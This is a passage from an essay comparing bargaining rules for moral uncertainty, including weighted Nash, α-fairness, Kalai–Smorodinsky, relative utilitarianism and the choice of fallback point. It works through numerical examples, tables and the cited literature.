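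A small move along the frontier shows why the product doesn't jump. Component i's term in the logarithm of the product is p_i log(u_i − d_i), where p_i is its weight, so a small increase in u_i raises the logarithm by p_i/(u_i − d_i) per unit. Near any given point, the product therefore behaves like a weighted sum in which each component's effective weight is its ordinary weight divided by its current gain, u_i − d_i. At the solution, a straight line with the slope set by these effective weights just touches the frontier, which is called the *tangency condition*.

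In Example 4 with a weight of 0.8, both components have gained 0.7 at the compromise, so A's effective weight is four times B's. Giving A one more unit takes only 2.33 units from B, so the move is worthwhile. As A gains and B loses, the ratio of their effective weights falls until it reaches 2.33 at (0.8, 0.47), where the movement stops. Under the weighted sum, the ratio stays at 4 and the outcome moves all the way to (1, 0). Under Nash bargaining, a component's effective weight grows without limit as its gain over its disagreement payoff approaches zero.

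A component with a substantial weight can't end up with nothing. Anbarci and Sun show that the weighted solution always gives each player at least its weight times the largest gain it could have had. At 60/40, component B gets at least 40% of its best possible gain, whatever the shape of the frontier, as long as lotteries are available. On a straight frontier that runs down to the disagreement payoffs, it gets exactly 40%, and on one that bends outward it usually gets more. Anbarci and Sun also prove that, for a given weight, only the weighted solution satisfies both this guarantee and independence of irrelevant alternatives.

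Even so, the product doesn't always respond less than the weighted sum. The weighted sum still picked Abdullah's disease project when the weights shifted from 50/50 to 60/40. Suppose we measure gains from each view's lowest score among cash transfers, the disease project and the leaflets. The disease project then gains 5 on the all-species view and 9 on the humans-only view, while the leaflets gain 10 and 0. At 50/50 the product also picks the disease project. But at 60/40 it picks a lottery with a 20% chance of funding the leaflets, and at 65/35 the chance is 30%. So the product replaces the weighted sum's single large jump with a gradual change, which in this case starts earlier.

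### Options that can't be divided

This smoothness depends on having intermediate points. Lotteries supply those points and make the solution unique. Suppose an agent must choose between two indivisible projects, with payoffs (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), and won't use a lottery. With disagreement at zero, the weighted products are 0.2^(1 − w) for A's favourite and 0.2^w for B's, so A's favourite wins whenever w is above 0.5.

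At 51/49 the products are about 0.454 and 0.440, and at 49/51 the order reverses. Shifting two points of weight from component A to component B therefore cuts A's payoff from 1 to 0.2, as it would under the weighted sum. The effective weights can't prevent this because they only balance small moves, and there are none available here. If the agent allowed lotteries, the jump would disappear. The expected payoffs would be 0.6 each at 50/50, and 0.72 and 0.48 at 60/40.

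Without lotteries, the solution may not be unique. At exactly 50/50 the two projects tie, and neither gives the equal payoffs that Nash's symmetry condition requires. Nakada and Nakamura allow non-convex feasible sets and let a solution contain several outcomes. That is a sensible way to report a tie, but the agent still has to choose one project, and a slight change in the weights breaks the tie.

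The product also cannot rank indivisible projects if each one leaves some component with no gain. If the options are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both products are zero at 50/50 and still zero at 99/1, so the agent gets no guidance even when it is almost certain of one theory.

The product handles mediocre compromises differently from the weighted sum. Suppose a third project worth 0.5 to both components is added to the pair (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1). The weighted sum never selects it, because the better of the other two always scores at least 0.6. The product selects it for weights between about 43% and 57%, so an agent who can't gamble and wants to avoid lopsided results has some reason to prefer the product. Payoffs still jump at 43% and 57%, but each component's payoff changes by 0.3 or 0.5 at each jump, rather than by 0.8 in a single jump.

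### Splitting the pot or tossing a coin

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that the example they call "Splitting the pot" doesn't favour the Nash product, although it seems to be the best case for it. In the example, a donor named James is torn between poverty relief and animal welfare, and the product recommends splitting his money between them even if returns are constant.

The formula uses each theory's expected payoff, averaged over ordinary chance events. The rule therefore ranks a 60/40 split and a 60/40 lottery for the whole budget equally, although most donors who want to split would not.

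Nash saw the same feature and accepted it. He noted that a fair bargain between two people might be to use "a probability method" to decide who gains. That can be reasonable between people, since each had a real chance, but James wanted to avoid staking everything on one cause, and this method doesn't let him do that.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also give a numerical example. Act *a* yields payoffs of (2, 1) if a fair coin lands heads and (1, 2) if it lands tails. Act *b* yields (2, 1) either way. With equal credences and a common scale, the weighted sum rates the acts equally. The product ranks *a* higher, because its expected payoff is 1.5 on both theories, and √(1.5 × 1.5) = 1.5 is more than √(2 × 1) ≈ 1.41. But however the coin lands, *a* yields 2 on one theory and 1 on the other, just as *b* does. They conclude that the product is averse to the wrong kind of risk. It penalises options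 with a low expected payoff on one theory, but not options that might turn out terribly on every theory, provided the averages are good.

The same preference for lotteries violates the independence axiom behind Harsanyi's theorem. At 50/50, giving everything to cause A and giving everything to cause B both have a product of zero, so the rule ranks them equally. Independence then requires a coin toss between them to be no better than either, but the toss has an expected payoff of 50 for each theory and beats both. If the coin lands for cause A, giving A all the money still has the lowest possible product, so if James applied the rule again before paying, he would toss again or split the money.

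Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't count the violation as an objection in itself, because any rule that truly differs from MEC has to break some axiom of expected utility theory. That seems a fair response to the axiom violation, but it doesn't help James decide whether to honour the toss.

They also consider a defence of tossing a coin. If thousands of donors each tossed a 60/40 coin, about 60% of the money would go to cause A, so the donors as a group would split their money even though no individual did. They reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem, and that we should first work out what a single agent ought to do. The defence also wouldn't work for a donor who is the main funder of both causes.

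Another possible reply is that James can use his dislike of gambling to break the tie, but this works only if the tie is exact. If splitting the money costs one unit in extra fees, the split pays 59.4 and 39.6 while the toss pays 60 and 40 in expectation, so the rule requires him to toss.

James could exclude deliberate lotteries. The 60/40 split would then be the unique solution, even after the fee, as long as the money was divisible. But excluding lotteries would bring back the jumps between indivisible projects, and it wouldn't exclude projects that are themselves risky. A venture with a 60% chance of helping only cause A and a 40% chance of helping only cause B could look exactly as good as the split.

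Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest that MEC handles James's case better. In their view, either returns to his spending aren't really constant, in which case a weighted sum may also recommend splitting, or splitting isn't really better than giving everything to one cause. This is part of why they tentatively favour a version of MEC overall. Another reason is that the product's recommendation depends on which decisions the agent considers together.

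## Between equal division and winner-take-all: curvature and rival bargaining rules

With constant returns, the weighted sum moves all the money when the weights cross 50/50, while the Nash product moves one unit for every point of weight. Both rules belong to a family with one adjustable number, α. If component i receives x_i units of a fixed budget, the rule chooses the split that maximises the total, over all components, of

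w_i × x_i^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

At α = 0 this is the weighted sum. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so w_i log x_i replaces it, and the rule becomes the weighted Nash solution.

Economists know the family from Anthony Atkinson's 1970 work on income inequality, where the parameter expresses what *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) calls the "relative inequality aversion" of whoever is judging. Engineers know it from Mo and Walrand's *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control* (2000), which used it to share network capacity between connections and called the result "fair" for any α. Ordinary internet traffic control corresponds to α = 2, according to *Fair Packing and Covering on a Relative Scale* (2018).

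Mo and Walrand also simulated the α = 1 rule with unequal weights. Five connections shared a bottleneck, with weights equal to 4%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 36% of the total. They received about 4.5%, 11.9%, 19.9%, 28.0% and 35.7% of the traffic, very close to their shares of the total weight.

### How far one point of weight goes

An extra unit of money for component A adds w_A / x_A^α to the total. At the best split this must equal the corresponding figure for component B, because otherwise moving a little money would raise the total. Therefore

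x_A / x_B = (w_A / w_B)^(1/α)

and each component's share is proportional to w_i^(1/α). If s is component A's share and w is its weight, a small change in w changes s at the rate

(1/α) × s(1 − s) / (w(1 − w))

At equal weights, s and w are both one half, so one point of weight moves 1/α points of share.

| α | Shares at 60/40 | Shares at 99/1 | Points of share moved per point of weight, at 50/50 |
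|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98/2 | 100/0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 69/31 | 100/0 | 2 |
| 1 (Nash) | 60/40 | 99/1 | 1 |
| 2 | 55/45 | 91/9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 51/49 | 61/39 | 0.1 |

As α goes to 0, the response at 50/50 grows without limit and the rule turns into the winner-take-all flip. As α goes to infinity, every component with positive weight gets an equal share. Mo and Walrand prove that on other frontiers the limit is the *max-min* outcome, in which no component can gain except at the expense of one that has no more than it does. The weights don't affect that limit. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, point out the same thing about a different family of rules, which runs from minimising total disagreement to minimising the largest disagreement.

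A high α makes the division less sensitive to drifting weights but more sensitive to ruling out an improbable theory. At α = 10, a theory with 1% credence gets 39 of the 100 units, and it loses all 39 if the agent rules it out. At α = 1, it would lose one unit. An agent that gives a few improbable theories some credence should therefore be wary of a high α.

We have no obvious way to choose α in advance, which *A Parametric, Second-Order Cone Representable Model of Fairness for Decision-Making Problems* (2024) describes as the general criticism of the family. We also can't infer α from a single decision, because a 69/31 split fits weights of 60/40 at α = 0.5, weights of 69/31 at α = 1, and weights of about 84/16 at α = 2.

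The best argument for α = 1 is that it doesn't require a common scale. When α is not 1, doubling all of component A's payoffs multiplies its term in the total by 2^(1 − α), which at α = 2 has the same effect as halving A's weight. At α = 1, doubling them only adds a constant to the total, so the choice stays the same. *Enabling Long-term Fairness in Dynamic Resource Allocation* (2022) uses this connection to absorb the weights into the units of utility for every α except 1.

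*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) objects that Nash's derivation depends on the strong assumption that different parties' utilities can't be compared. I think that is right, so the case for α = 1 applies only to agents that can't compare the stakes across their theories.

### Two places the curve can come from

At 60/40, the shares for α = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 match those from the plain weighted sum under nearly constant, square-root and logarithmic returns, because the formulas are identical. Diminishing returns to money within the components have the same effect on the split as curvature in the rule that combines them.

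Atkinson's measure allows both readings. Sattinger (2019) bases it on the principle that moving a little income from a richer person to a poorer one should raise the sum of utilities, which attributes the curvature to individuals' utility functions. LIS (2017), an income-data centre, instead emphasises that the parameter makes a view about distributive justice explicit, and sees "nothing inherently utilitarian" in Atkinson's formulation.

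The two curves can also combine. Suppose each component's utility is money to the power 1 − ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, and the rule then applies α to those utilities. The exponents multiply, and the split is the one that a single curvature of

α + ρ − αρ

would give. With square-root returns and α = 0.5, this comes to 0.75, and weights of 60/40 produce a 63/37 split. If α is 1, the total is 1 whatever ρ is, which is why diminishing returns of this kind made no difference to the Nash split.

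So we can't locate the curve from the split, but we can with a gamble. Suppose a donor at 60/40 gives 69 units to cause A and 31 to cause B, and we offer to replace that split with a lottery that has a 69% chance of giving everything to A and otherwise gives everything to B. If returns follow the square root and the donor adds up weighted utilities, the split scores 0.72 and the lottery 0.54. If returns are constant and the donor applies α = 0.5 to each component's expected payoff, the split and the lottery score the same.

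Curvature from diminishing returns depends on the causes and how much money they already have, so it mostly disappears for a small donor, whereas curvature in the rule stays the same for any budget.

### Kalai–Smorodinsky: no flat range

Besides changing α, one can depart from Nash by using a different rule. Under Nash's rule, adding options can leave someone worse off, as *Operational Research* (2023) describes. The best-known rival rule, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, addresses this problem.

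On the frontier with corners (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), the equal-weight Nash solution is (0.7, 0.7). Adding an option worth (1, 0.6) lets component B get at least as much as before, and usually more, whatever component A gets. But the Nash solution moves to (1, 0.6), so B drops from 0.7 to 0.6. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with *individual monotonicity*, which rules out such a loss. Their rule picks the frontier point where each component gets the same fraction of the most it could get. Under this rule, the added option raises B from 0.7 to 0.71.

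William Thomson's weighted version starts from the disagreement point and raises the two fractions in proportion to the weights until the outcome reaches the boundary of the feasible set. *An Asymmetric Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (Dubra 2003) characterises another version that adds one step. If one component could still gain from that boundary point without the other losing, the rule gives it that gain.

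On the three-cornered frontier at 60/40, both versions of Kalai–Smorodinsky select the point where A's payoff is one and a half times B's, about (0.78, 0.52). This is a lottery with a 26% chance of A's favourite option and a 74% chance of the compromise. The weighted Nash solution is still the compromise itself, (0.7, 0.7), whereas Kalai–Smorodinsky moves away from it as soon as the weights move from 50/50. Component B loses 18% of its range for a ten-point shift, nearly twice what counts as a modest response. Kalai–Smorodinsky is therefore a worse choice than Nash for an agent with a good compromise and unsteady weights.

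García Segarra and Ginés Vilar, in *Weighted Proportional Losses Solution*, propose a rule based on losses instead, in which each component's loss, as a fraction of its best payoff, is inversely proportional to its weight. At 60/40 this gives (0.74, 0.61), about halfway between the other two results. They also note that the extra step in Dubra's rule makes that rule discontinuous. Suppose the frontier runs straight from (0, 1) to (1, 0.5) and the weights are 90/10. Dubra's rule picks (1, 0.5). Now suppose A's payoff at that last point is 0.999 instead, and A can get the remaining 0.001 only by leaving B with nothing. B's payoff under Dubra's rule then falls from 0.5 to about 0.11, even though the weights are the same and the options have barely changed.

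The axioms behind the original rule are also compatible only for two players. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) cites Alvin Roth's proof that no rule satisfies them all for three or more. *The Asymmetric Leximin Solution* (Driesen, 2012) extends Dubra's version to larger groups. It raises everyone's fraction in proportion to the weights, freezes the fractions of players who can't gain any more, and continues with the rest.

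When applied to moral theories, this extension has the same counting problem that undermined My Favourite Theory. Suppose an agent facing a straight frontier splits its 60% credence in utilitarianism equally between two versions, both of which favour cause A. The three fractions now rise in the ratio 3 : 3 : 4. Both utilitarian versions benefit from the same money, so the process stops when cause A has 3/7 of the budget. The split has cut A's funding from 60 units to about 43, even though the difference between the two versions has no bearing on the choice. The Nash product would still give A 60. I find this a stronger objection to weighted Kalai–Smorodinsky than its sensitivity near the compromise, at least where the components are moral theories.

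### Relative utilitarianism brings the jumps back

A third approach, the *relative utilitarian* solution, rescales each component's utilities so that disagreement is 0 and its best available option is 1, then adds the rescaled utilities across components. The weighted version multiplies each rescaled utility by its component's weight before adding.

The payoffs in the three-cornered example already run from 0 to 1, so here the rule is the weighted sum, and its outcome jumps when A's weight passes 0.7. The table gives the payoffs to A and B.

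| Rule | 50/50 | 60/40 | 80/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Nash | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.47 |
| Weighted Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.78, 0.52 | 0.90, 0.23 |
| Weighted proportional losses | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.74, 0.61 | 0.84, 0.37 |
| Weighted relative utilitarian | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.70 | 1, 0 |

Peitler's *Rational Bargaining* (2024) gives the first set of axioms for the weighted version. Two of them concern lotteries. *No benefit of randomization* requires that an option chosen when lotteries are unavailable still be among the best when they become available. *Convexity* requires that any available lottery between two best options also be among the best. The other axioms are Pareto optimality, scale invariance and a weak form of independence that applies only when everyone's best payoff stays the same. Adding a symmetry condition leaves only the equal-weight rule.

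Dropping symmetry allows other rules besides the weighted one, such as a rule that settles every tie in A's favour, so Peitler needs two more axioms. One, an independence condition, requires that two tied options stay tied when each is mixed with the same chance of everyone getting their best payoff.

The other, called *continuity*, requires that if an option the rule rejects is mixed with a growing chance that everyone gets their best payoff, the mixture must at some point exactly tie with the options the rule chose. It does not concern small changes in the weights.

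Peitler illustrates this with a choice between dividing a dollar between two people and making a risky investment that pays the second person a dollar for sure and the first a dollar with probability λ. Under weights of 60/40, giving the dollar to the first person scores 0.6 and the investment scores 0.6λ + 0.4, so they tie at λ = 1/3, which satisfies the axiom. But as λ rises past 1/3, the first person's expected payoff falls from 1 to 1/3. Without the investment, the whole dollar still switches from one person to the other when the weights cross 50/50.

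On a straight frontier at 50/50, every division of the money is a solution, and the rule doesn't select among them. Peitler accepts a coin flip or an even split as a secondary principle for choosing one. At 51/49, the rule leaves the agent no choice.

Nakada and Nakamura also allow several answers, but theirs can change gradually. In one of their "coarse" Nash solutions, an agent considers several sets of weights and rejects an option only if some alternative beats it under all of them. If the weights could be anywhere from 50/50 to 60/40, the agent keeps every split in that range on a straight frontier. If the agent applied the same test to the weighted sum, with weights anywhere from 49/51 to 51/49, it would keep every possible split.

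### What the axioms settle

Without symmetry, neither Pareto optimality nor scale invariance nor monotonicity prevents component A from taking everything. Driesen points out that Dubra's original class includes two rules in which one side has no weight. *Strong individual rationality* removes them by requiring every component to do strictly better than it would under disagreement. Roth showed in 1977 that this condition can replace Pareto optimality in Nash's list of axioms, and *Efficiency-free characterizations of the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (2014) derives analogous results for that solution. The condition still allows very lopsided outcomes, since a component with 1% of the weight may get 1% of the money.

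Strong individual rationality conflicts with Peitler's lottery axiom, no benefit of randomization. Suppose an agent has one indivisible grant to allocate, worth either (1, 0) or (0, 1) to its two value components. Without lotteries, Pareto optimality forces the agent to choose one of these. If lotteries become available, no benefit of randomization requires that choice to remain among the best, but strong individual rationality rules it out because one component gets nothing. An agent that uses strong individual rationality to avoid winner-take-all outcomes must therefore sometimes strictly prefer a lottery to each of its possible outcomes.

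Peitler shows how much expected payoff that preference can sacrifice. Suppose a device destroys the grant with probability c and otherwise assigns it by a fair coin toss. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both select the device over awarding the grant outright for any c below 1. They do so even when the chance of destruction is 99%, because the device gives each component an expected payoff of 0.005, while an outright award leaves one with zero. The relative utilitarian rule rejects the device whenever c is above 0.

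Peitler responds to the argument that coin tosses are fair by saying that people's feelings about procedure should be counted in the payoffs, and that a rational arbitrator has no reason to prefer a toss made in secret.

But an agent can avoid most winner-take-all outcomes without paying for coin tosses if it applies the curve to what each component actually ends up with, then averages over chance. With constant returns, α = 0.5 and weights of 60/40, it would split a divisible budget 69/31 and strictly prefer the split to a lottery. It would give an indivisible grant to cause A outright. The agent would need a common scale, and it would have to override its components on some gambles. For example, it would choose a sure split of 68 and 30 over a lottery worth 69 and 31 in expectation, although both components prefer the lottery. For a donor like James, who wants to split his money because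 he dislikes staking everything on one cause, overriding them is probably the smallest of these concessions.

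## The fallback if no bargain is struck

The Nash rule measures each component's gain from the disagreement point, which gave both components zero in most of the examples so far. Moving this point can change the outcome far more than changing the weights does.

Take a straight frontier on which the two payoffs sum to 1, and let w be component A's weight. At the Nash solution, weight divided by gain is the same for both components, so their gains are in the ratio w to 1 − w. Together the gains make up the *surplus*, 1 − d_A − d_B, which is what a deal adds to the fallback. Component A gets its fallback plus a fraction w of the surplus:

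u_A = d_A + w(1 − d_A − d_B)

(If this is above 1 or below 0, the solution is the nearer end of the frontier.) A's payoff rises with its weight at a rate equal to the surplus. It also rises with A's fallback at a rate of 1 − w, and falls with B's fallback at a rate of w.

| Fallback for A, B | Surplus | A's payoff at 50/50 | A's payoff at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
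| 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| −10, −10 | 21 | 0.50 | 1 |

If component A's fallback is worth 0.2 and component B's is worth 0.6, A gets less than a third of the payoff despite having 60% of the bargaining weight. If B's fallback is already the best B can get, A gets nothing, even with 99% of the weight.

When the fallback is terrible for both components, small changes in weight can shift the Nash rule's outcome dramatically. If the fallback gives each component −10, the outcome goes from everything for B to everything for A as A's weight rises from about 47.6% to 52.4%. Both components gain so much over the fallback that moving along the frontier hardly changes their gains, and the rule behaves almost like a weighted sum. So how gradually the Nash rule responds to reweighting depends on the fallback.

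### The worst outcome for each

One candidate for the fallback is what Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the anti-utopia point, which gives each theory its lowest payoff among the available options. We can identify it from the options without further assumptions, and it produces the proportional result in a choice between two options.

Unfortunately, this fallback changes when someone adds an option that nobody wants. The grant-maker Abdullah also has a fourth application, for migraine research that would inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. It scores −50 on the all-species view and 0 on the humans-only view, so cash transfers beat it on both. Without this application, the disease project has the highest product of gains at 50/50. With it, the all-species view's fallback drops from 10 to −50. Cash transfers now gain 60 and 10 on the two views, for a product of 600, while the disease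 project gains 65 and 9, for a product of 585, so the grant goes to cash transfers instead.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest looking for the worst outcomes only on the Pareto frontier, which excludes the rat experiments. But withdrawing the vegan leaflets, which are on the frontier, still changes the result. The fallback becomes 10 and 9, and the rule recommends a coin toss between cash transfers and the disease project, although it picked the disease project when the leaflets were available. Nash's independence condition doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the fallback stays fixed.

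### How a 1% theory can win outright

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects aren't sentient but devotes almost all her time and money to them because she knows that about 10^19 are alive at any time. Philosophers call it *fanaticism* when a theory with tiny weight controls the outcome because the stakes would be enormous if it were true.

Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that the Nash rule resists this kind of fanaticism, because rescaling one theory's scores doesn't change the choice. But a low-credence theory can also win because of the fallback.

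Suppose the only options are a, which component A favours, and b, which component B favours, along with lotteries between them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that b wins outright if

(1 − w)/w > [(u_A(a) − u_A(b)) / (u_A(b) − d_A)] × [(u_B(b) − d_B) / (u_B(b) − u_B(a))]

The first fraction on the right is what A loses by giving way, divided by what A still gains over a breakdown. The second is what B gains over a breakdown, divided by what B would lose by giving way.

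Let B have 1% credence, let the options be worth (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the fallback be worth (−1000, 0). The right-hand side is 1/1000 × 1, or 0.001, and the left-hand side is 1/99, or about 0.01. B therefore gets its option for certain, as it would at any credence above about 0.1%. With a fallback of (0, 0), B would get only a 1% chance of its option.

This is because A's effective weight is its credence divided by its gain. At option b, A has already gained 1,000 over the fallback, so its effective weight is 0.99/1000, about a tenth of B's 0.01/1. The unlikely theory prevails here because the likely one has so much to lose if bargaining breaks down, whereas insects dominate Heiyau's decision because the stakes are so high under the unlikely theory.

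Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether real cases meet the condition and whether fanaticism is a fault. They think the Nash rule is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than MEC. But if the fallback is the worst available outcome for each theory, adding one option worth −1000 to A and 0 to B is enough to meet the condition. Nobody would choose that option, but adding it would let the 1% theory determine the decision. This is a much stronger reason to ignore dominated options than the problem with Abdullah's grant.

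### A lottery, or doing nothing

The random dictator lottery, in which each theory's chance of deciding equals its credence, can also serve as the fallback. It protects theories with high credence, because a theory with 99% credence is guaranteed at least the value of a 99% chance of its favourite option. When the frontier is straight, the lottery leaves no surplus to bargain over, so each theory's payoff equals its credence.

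On other frontiers, the weights affect the outcome through both the fallback and the exponents. On the frontier with corners (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), the agent stays at the compromise for weights from 30% to 70% when the fallback is zero, but only from about 44% to 56% when the fallback is a random dictator.

Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* (2022), objects that this fallback penalises risk-averse theories. In Lloyd's example, a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. Suppose the health theory values a share h of the money at √h, while the other theory values money linearly. A 60% chance of all the money is then worth the same to the health theory as a guaranteed 36%. Because the health theory would accept so little, the Nash rule gives it only about half of the money.

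Using each theory's worst outcome as the fallback doesn't help, since the health theory then gets about 43%. (Curvature didn't affect the split earlier because both components had the same curve.) Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should affect how much money it gets. That seems right, since disliking gambles doesn't make a theory less likely to be true.

Doing nothing is a more familiar fallback, and adding or removing other options doesn't change it. But it is often the best option according to one of the theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a runaway trolley that will kill two strangers unless you push a man called George into its path. One theory requires you to push him and the other forbids it. If doing nothing is the fallback, no bargain can improve on it according to the theory that forbids pushing. The bargaining approach therefore implies that you should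 leave George alone, whether your credence in the theory that requires pushing is 10% or 99%.

### Owning a share

Kaczmarek and colleagues' *Moral Marketplace Theory* treats moral theories as property owners. If they strike no bargain, each theory spends its own share of the money as it likes, with the share set by the agent's credence in that theory. The theories trade only if a deal is better for each of them than spending separately. Kaczmarek and colleagues choose among such deals using the *unweighted* Nash product, so credence determines each theory's share but isn't also an exponent in the product.

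In Torn Up, the two theories have nothing to trade, so Jane splits her donation 60/40. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that their theory "builds in" proportional giving as the default.

Lloyd, who defends a similar theory, thinks that ownership is a better basis for choosing a fallback than Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's test of satisfactory advice, because trade naturally starts from a fair share of the resources. Ownership makes the choice less arbitrary, but someone who doesn't already find proportional giving attractive has little reason to think that a theory with 40% credence owns 40% of the money.

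The theory departs from proportional giving in a case called "Procreation". Jane is evenly torn between total utilitarianism, on which more happy people make the world better, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is gravely wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme, or bed nets that protect children from malaria. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to each, the theories' scores are

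- total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

If each theory spends its half on its favourite programme, the two programmes cancel out and both theories score zero. Neither theory would switch to nets on its own, because its favourite programme does more good by its own standard whatever the other theory does. But if both agree to fund nets, each scores 3. The product of their scores is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is largest when all the money goes to nets.

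Kaczmarek and colleagues work this out only for equal credences, but we can extend the calculation. Let p be Jane's credence in total utilitarianism. The fallback now gives total utilitarianism 10(2p − 1) and anti-natalism the negative of that. If Jane puts f into fertility and the rest into nets, the theories score 3 + 7f and 3 − 13f, and the product of their gains is largest at

f = (200p − 109)/91

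This is negative when p is below 54.5%, so, by symmetry, Jane funds only nets when her credence is between 45.5% and 54.5%. Beyond that range, she moves about 2.2% of her money from nets to the favoured programme for each extra percentage point of credence. Using credences as exponents too would narrow the range to between 46.5% and 53.5%.

Other fallbacks give very different results. The table shows the percentage of Jane's money that goes to fertility, and the rest goes to nets. The columns for worst outcomes and doing nothing use the weighted Nash product, and the last column assumes that the two theories' scores share a scale.

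| Credence in total utilitarianism | Own shares (Moral Marketplace) | Worst outcomes | Doing nothing | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 34 | 14 | 3 | 100 |
| 90% | 78 | 71 | 16 | 100 |
| 99% | 98 | 97 | 22 | 100 |

If the fallback is doing nothing, anti-natalism can block any deal it scores below zero, so fertility can't get more than about 23% of the money. A theory with 1% credence then determines where most of the money goes. At 70% credence, changing the fallback from doing nothing to own shares moves 31% of Jane's money. Raising her credence from 70% to 99%, with doing nothing as the fallback, moves only 19%.

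*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022), an early version of the marketplace idea, suggests that such trades may fail when the shares are very unequal. If one theory has £1,000 and its opponent has £1, the richer theory may prefer putting up with a little opposition to giving up its favourite cause. That is true of a deal that moves all the money to the compromise, but the theories could still redirect £1 each to it, since those two pounds would otherwise cancel out.

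Lloyd's *property rights approach* starts from the same fallback but chooses the deal by a different rule, *Position Maximin*, because the Nash product can't accommodate theories that don't handle risk by expected utility. The rule considers only efficient deals that are acceptable to every theory. For each theory, a deal's score is the fraction of these deals that the theory ranks no higher than that one. The rule then picks the deal with the highest minimum score across theories. With two theories and one sum of money, this is usually the midpoint of the acceptable range.

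In Procreation, the midpoint moves as soon as the credences leave 50/50, by about 1.5% of the money for each point of credence. At 60/40, fertility gets 15%, compared with 12% under the unweighted Nash product. So even with the fallback settled, the choice of rule determines whether a small change in credence has any effect.

### Shares in an indivisible choice

The decision whether to push George can't be divided so that one theory gets 40% of it. For such cases, Kaczmarek et al. and Lloyd instead propose a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals its credence. The theories can make deals before the draw.

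In "Mining Safari", giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and canaries in another, and a flood is coming. One theory counts all animals equally, and the other gives canaries a lower moral status. Under the first theory, protecting the giraffes scores 10, protecting the canaries scores 20, and blocking neither shaft, which saves some of each, scores 16. Under the second, the scores are 10, 5 and 8. A 50/50 lottery between protecting the giraffes and protecting the canaries is worth 15 under the first theory and 7.5 under the second, so blocking neither shaft scores higher than the lottery under both theories.

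This agreement is fragile. If the theories can also bargain over the probability of each option, the unweighted Nash product recommends a 100% chance of blocking neither shaft only when credence in the equal-status theory is between 48% and 52%. Above 52%, it adds a chance of protecting the canaries that grows with credence in that theory.

Some people dislike leaving such decisions to chance. In the trolley case, 10% credence that you should push George would mean a 10% chance of killing him. One of the three philosophers behind the Moral Marketplace Theory finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The three offer an alternative in which the theories bargain over the lottery and you then take the option with the highest probability. You would leave George alone, but the outcome would again jump as credences shift. In Mining Safari, you would block neither shaft until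 your credence in the equal-status theory reached about 76%. You would then switch to protecting the canaries, and the other theory's score would drop from 8 to 5.

### Defaults in practice

In the comments on John's *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (2025), a researcher at Rethink Priorities described running into this problem. The team had added Nash bargaining to the *Moral Parliament Tool*, which models how an agent might divide money between charities under moral uncertainty. The results depended heavily on the default, and any worldview content with the default had disproportionate bargaining power.

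The team first set the default as each worldview spending its own slice of the budget. Each worldview usually had projects well suited to it, so they all preferred the default to any deal. Using a neutral zero as the default instead produced compromises, but many worldviews would rather have had their own slice. These results support the ownership fallback in one way, since an agent that uses it will rarely have to work out a complicated deal. They also suggest that deals like the one in Procreation are uncommon.

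Another commenter doubted that defaults would matter much. The researcher gave a counterexample with two worldviews, one concerned with suffering everywhere and one concerned only with its own locality. Compared with the status quo, option A gives them gains of 2 and 10, and option B gives them 4 and 6. The products of the gains are 20 for A and 24 for B, so B wins. Compared with the worst possible outcome, the gains are 10,002 and 12 for A and 10,004 and 8 for B. The products are about 120,000 for A and 80,000 for B, so A wins.

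To get option B, the first worldview needs about 42% of the weight if the fallback is the status quo, but more than 99.95% if the fallback is the worst possible outcome. It loses influence in the second case because it has so much at stake that the difference between the two options is tiny next to the catastrophe it could have faced.

### Threats

Bargainers have a reason to make threats if lowering an opponent's fallback improves their own payoff. The same commenter recommended *Unifying Bargaining*, a series of posts by Diffractor, partly because it deals with this problem. The series covers several ways of dividing gains, including the CoCo value, for which each side picks the fallback that maximises its own payoff minus its opponent's.

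In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor imagines a player who acquires a way to hurt an opponent. The player is indifferent to using it, but the opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid it. Under the CoCo value, the player can demand $500. The surplus formula gives the same answer at equal weights, because lowering one side's fallback by $1,000 raises the other side's payoff by $500. Players therefore have an incentive to invent increasingly harmful weapons, even if they never use them.

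Diffractor suggests allowing only fallbacks in which each side's plan is its best response to the other's. A threat that would also hurt the player who carried it out usually fails this test. But there may be many such fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose among them, and Diffractor presents the problem as unsolved. One commenter suggested using whatever actually happens when talks fail, but added that we don't observe this when the parties reach agreement. With moral theories, there are no real talks to observe.

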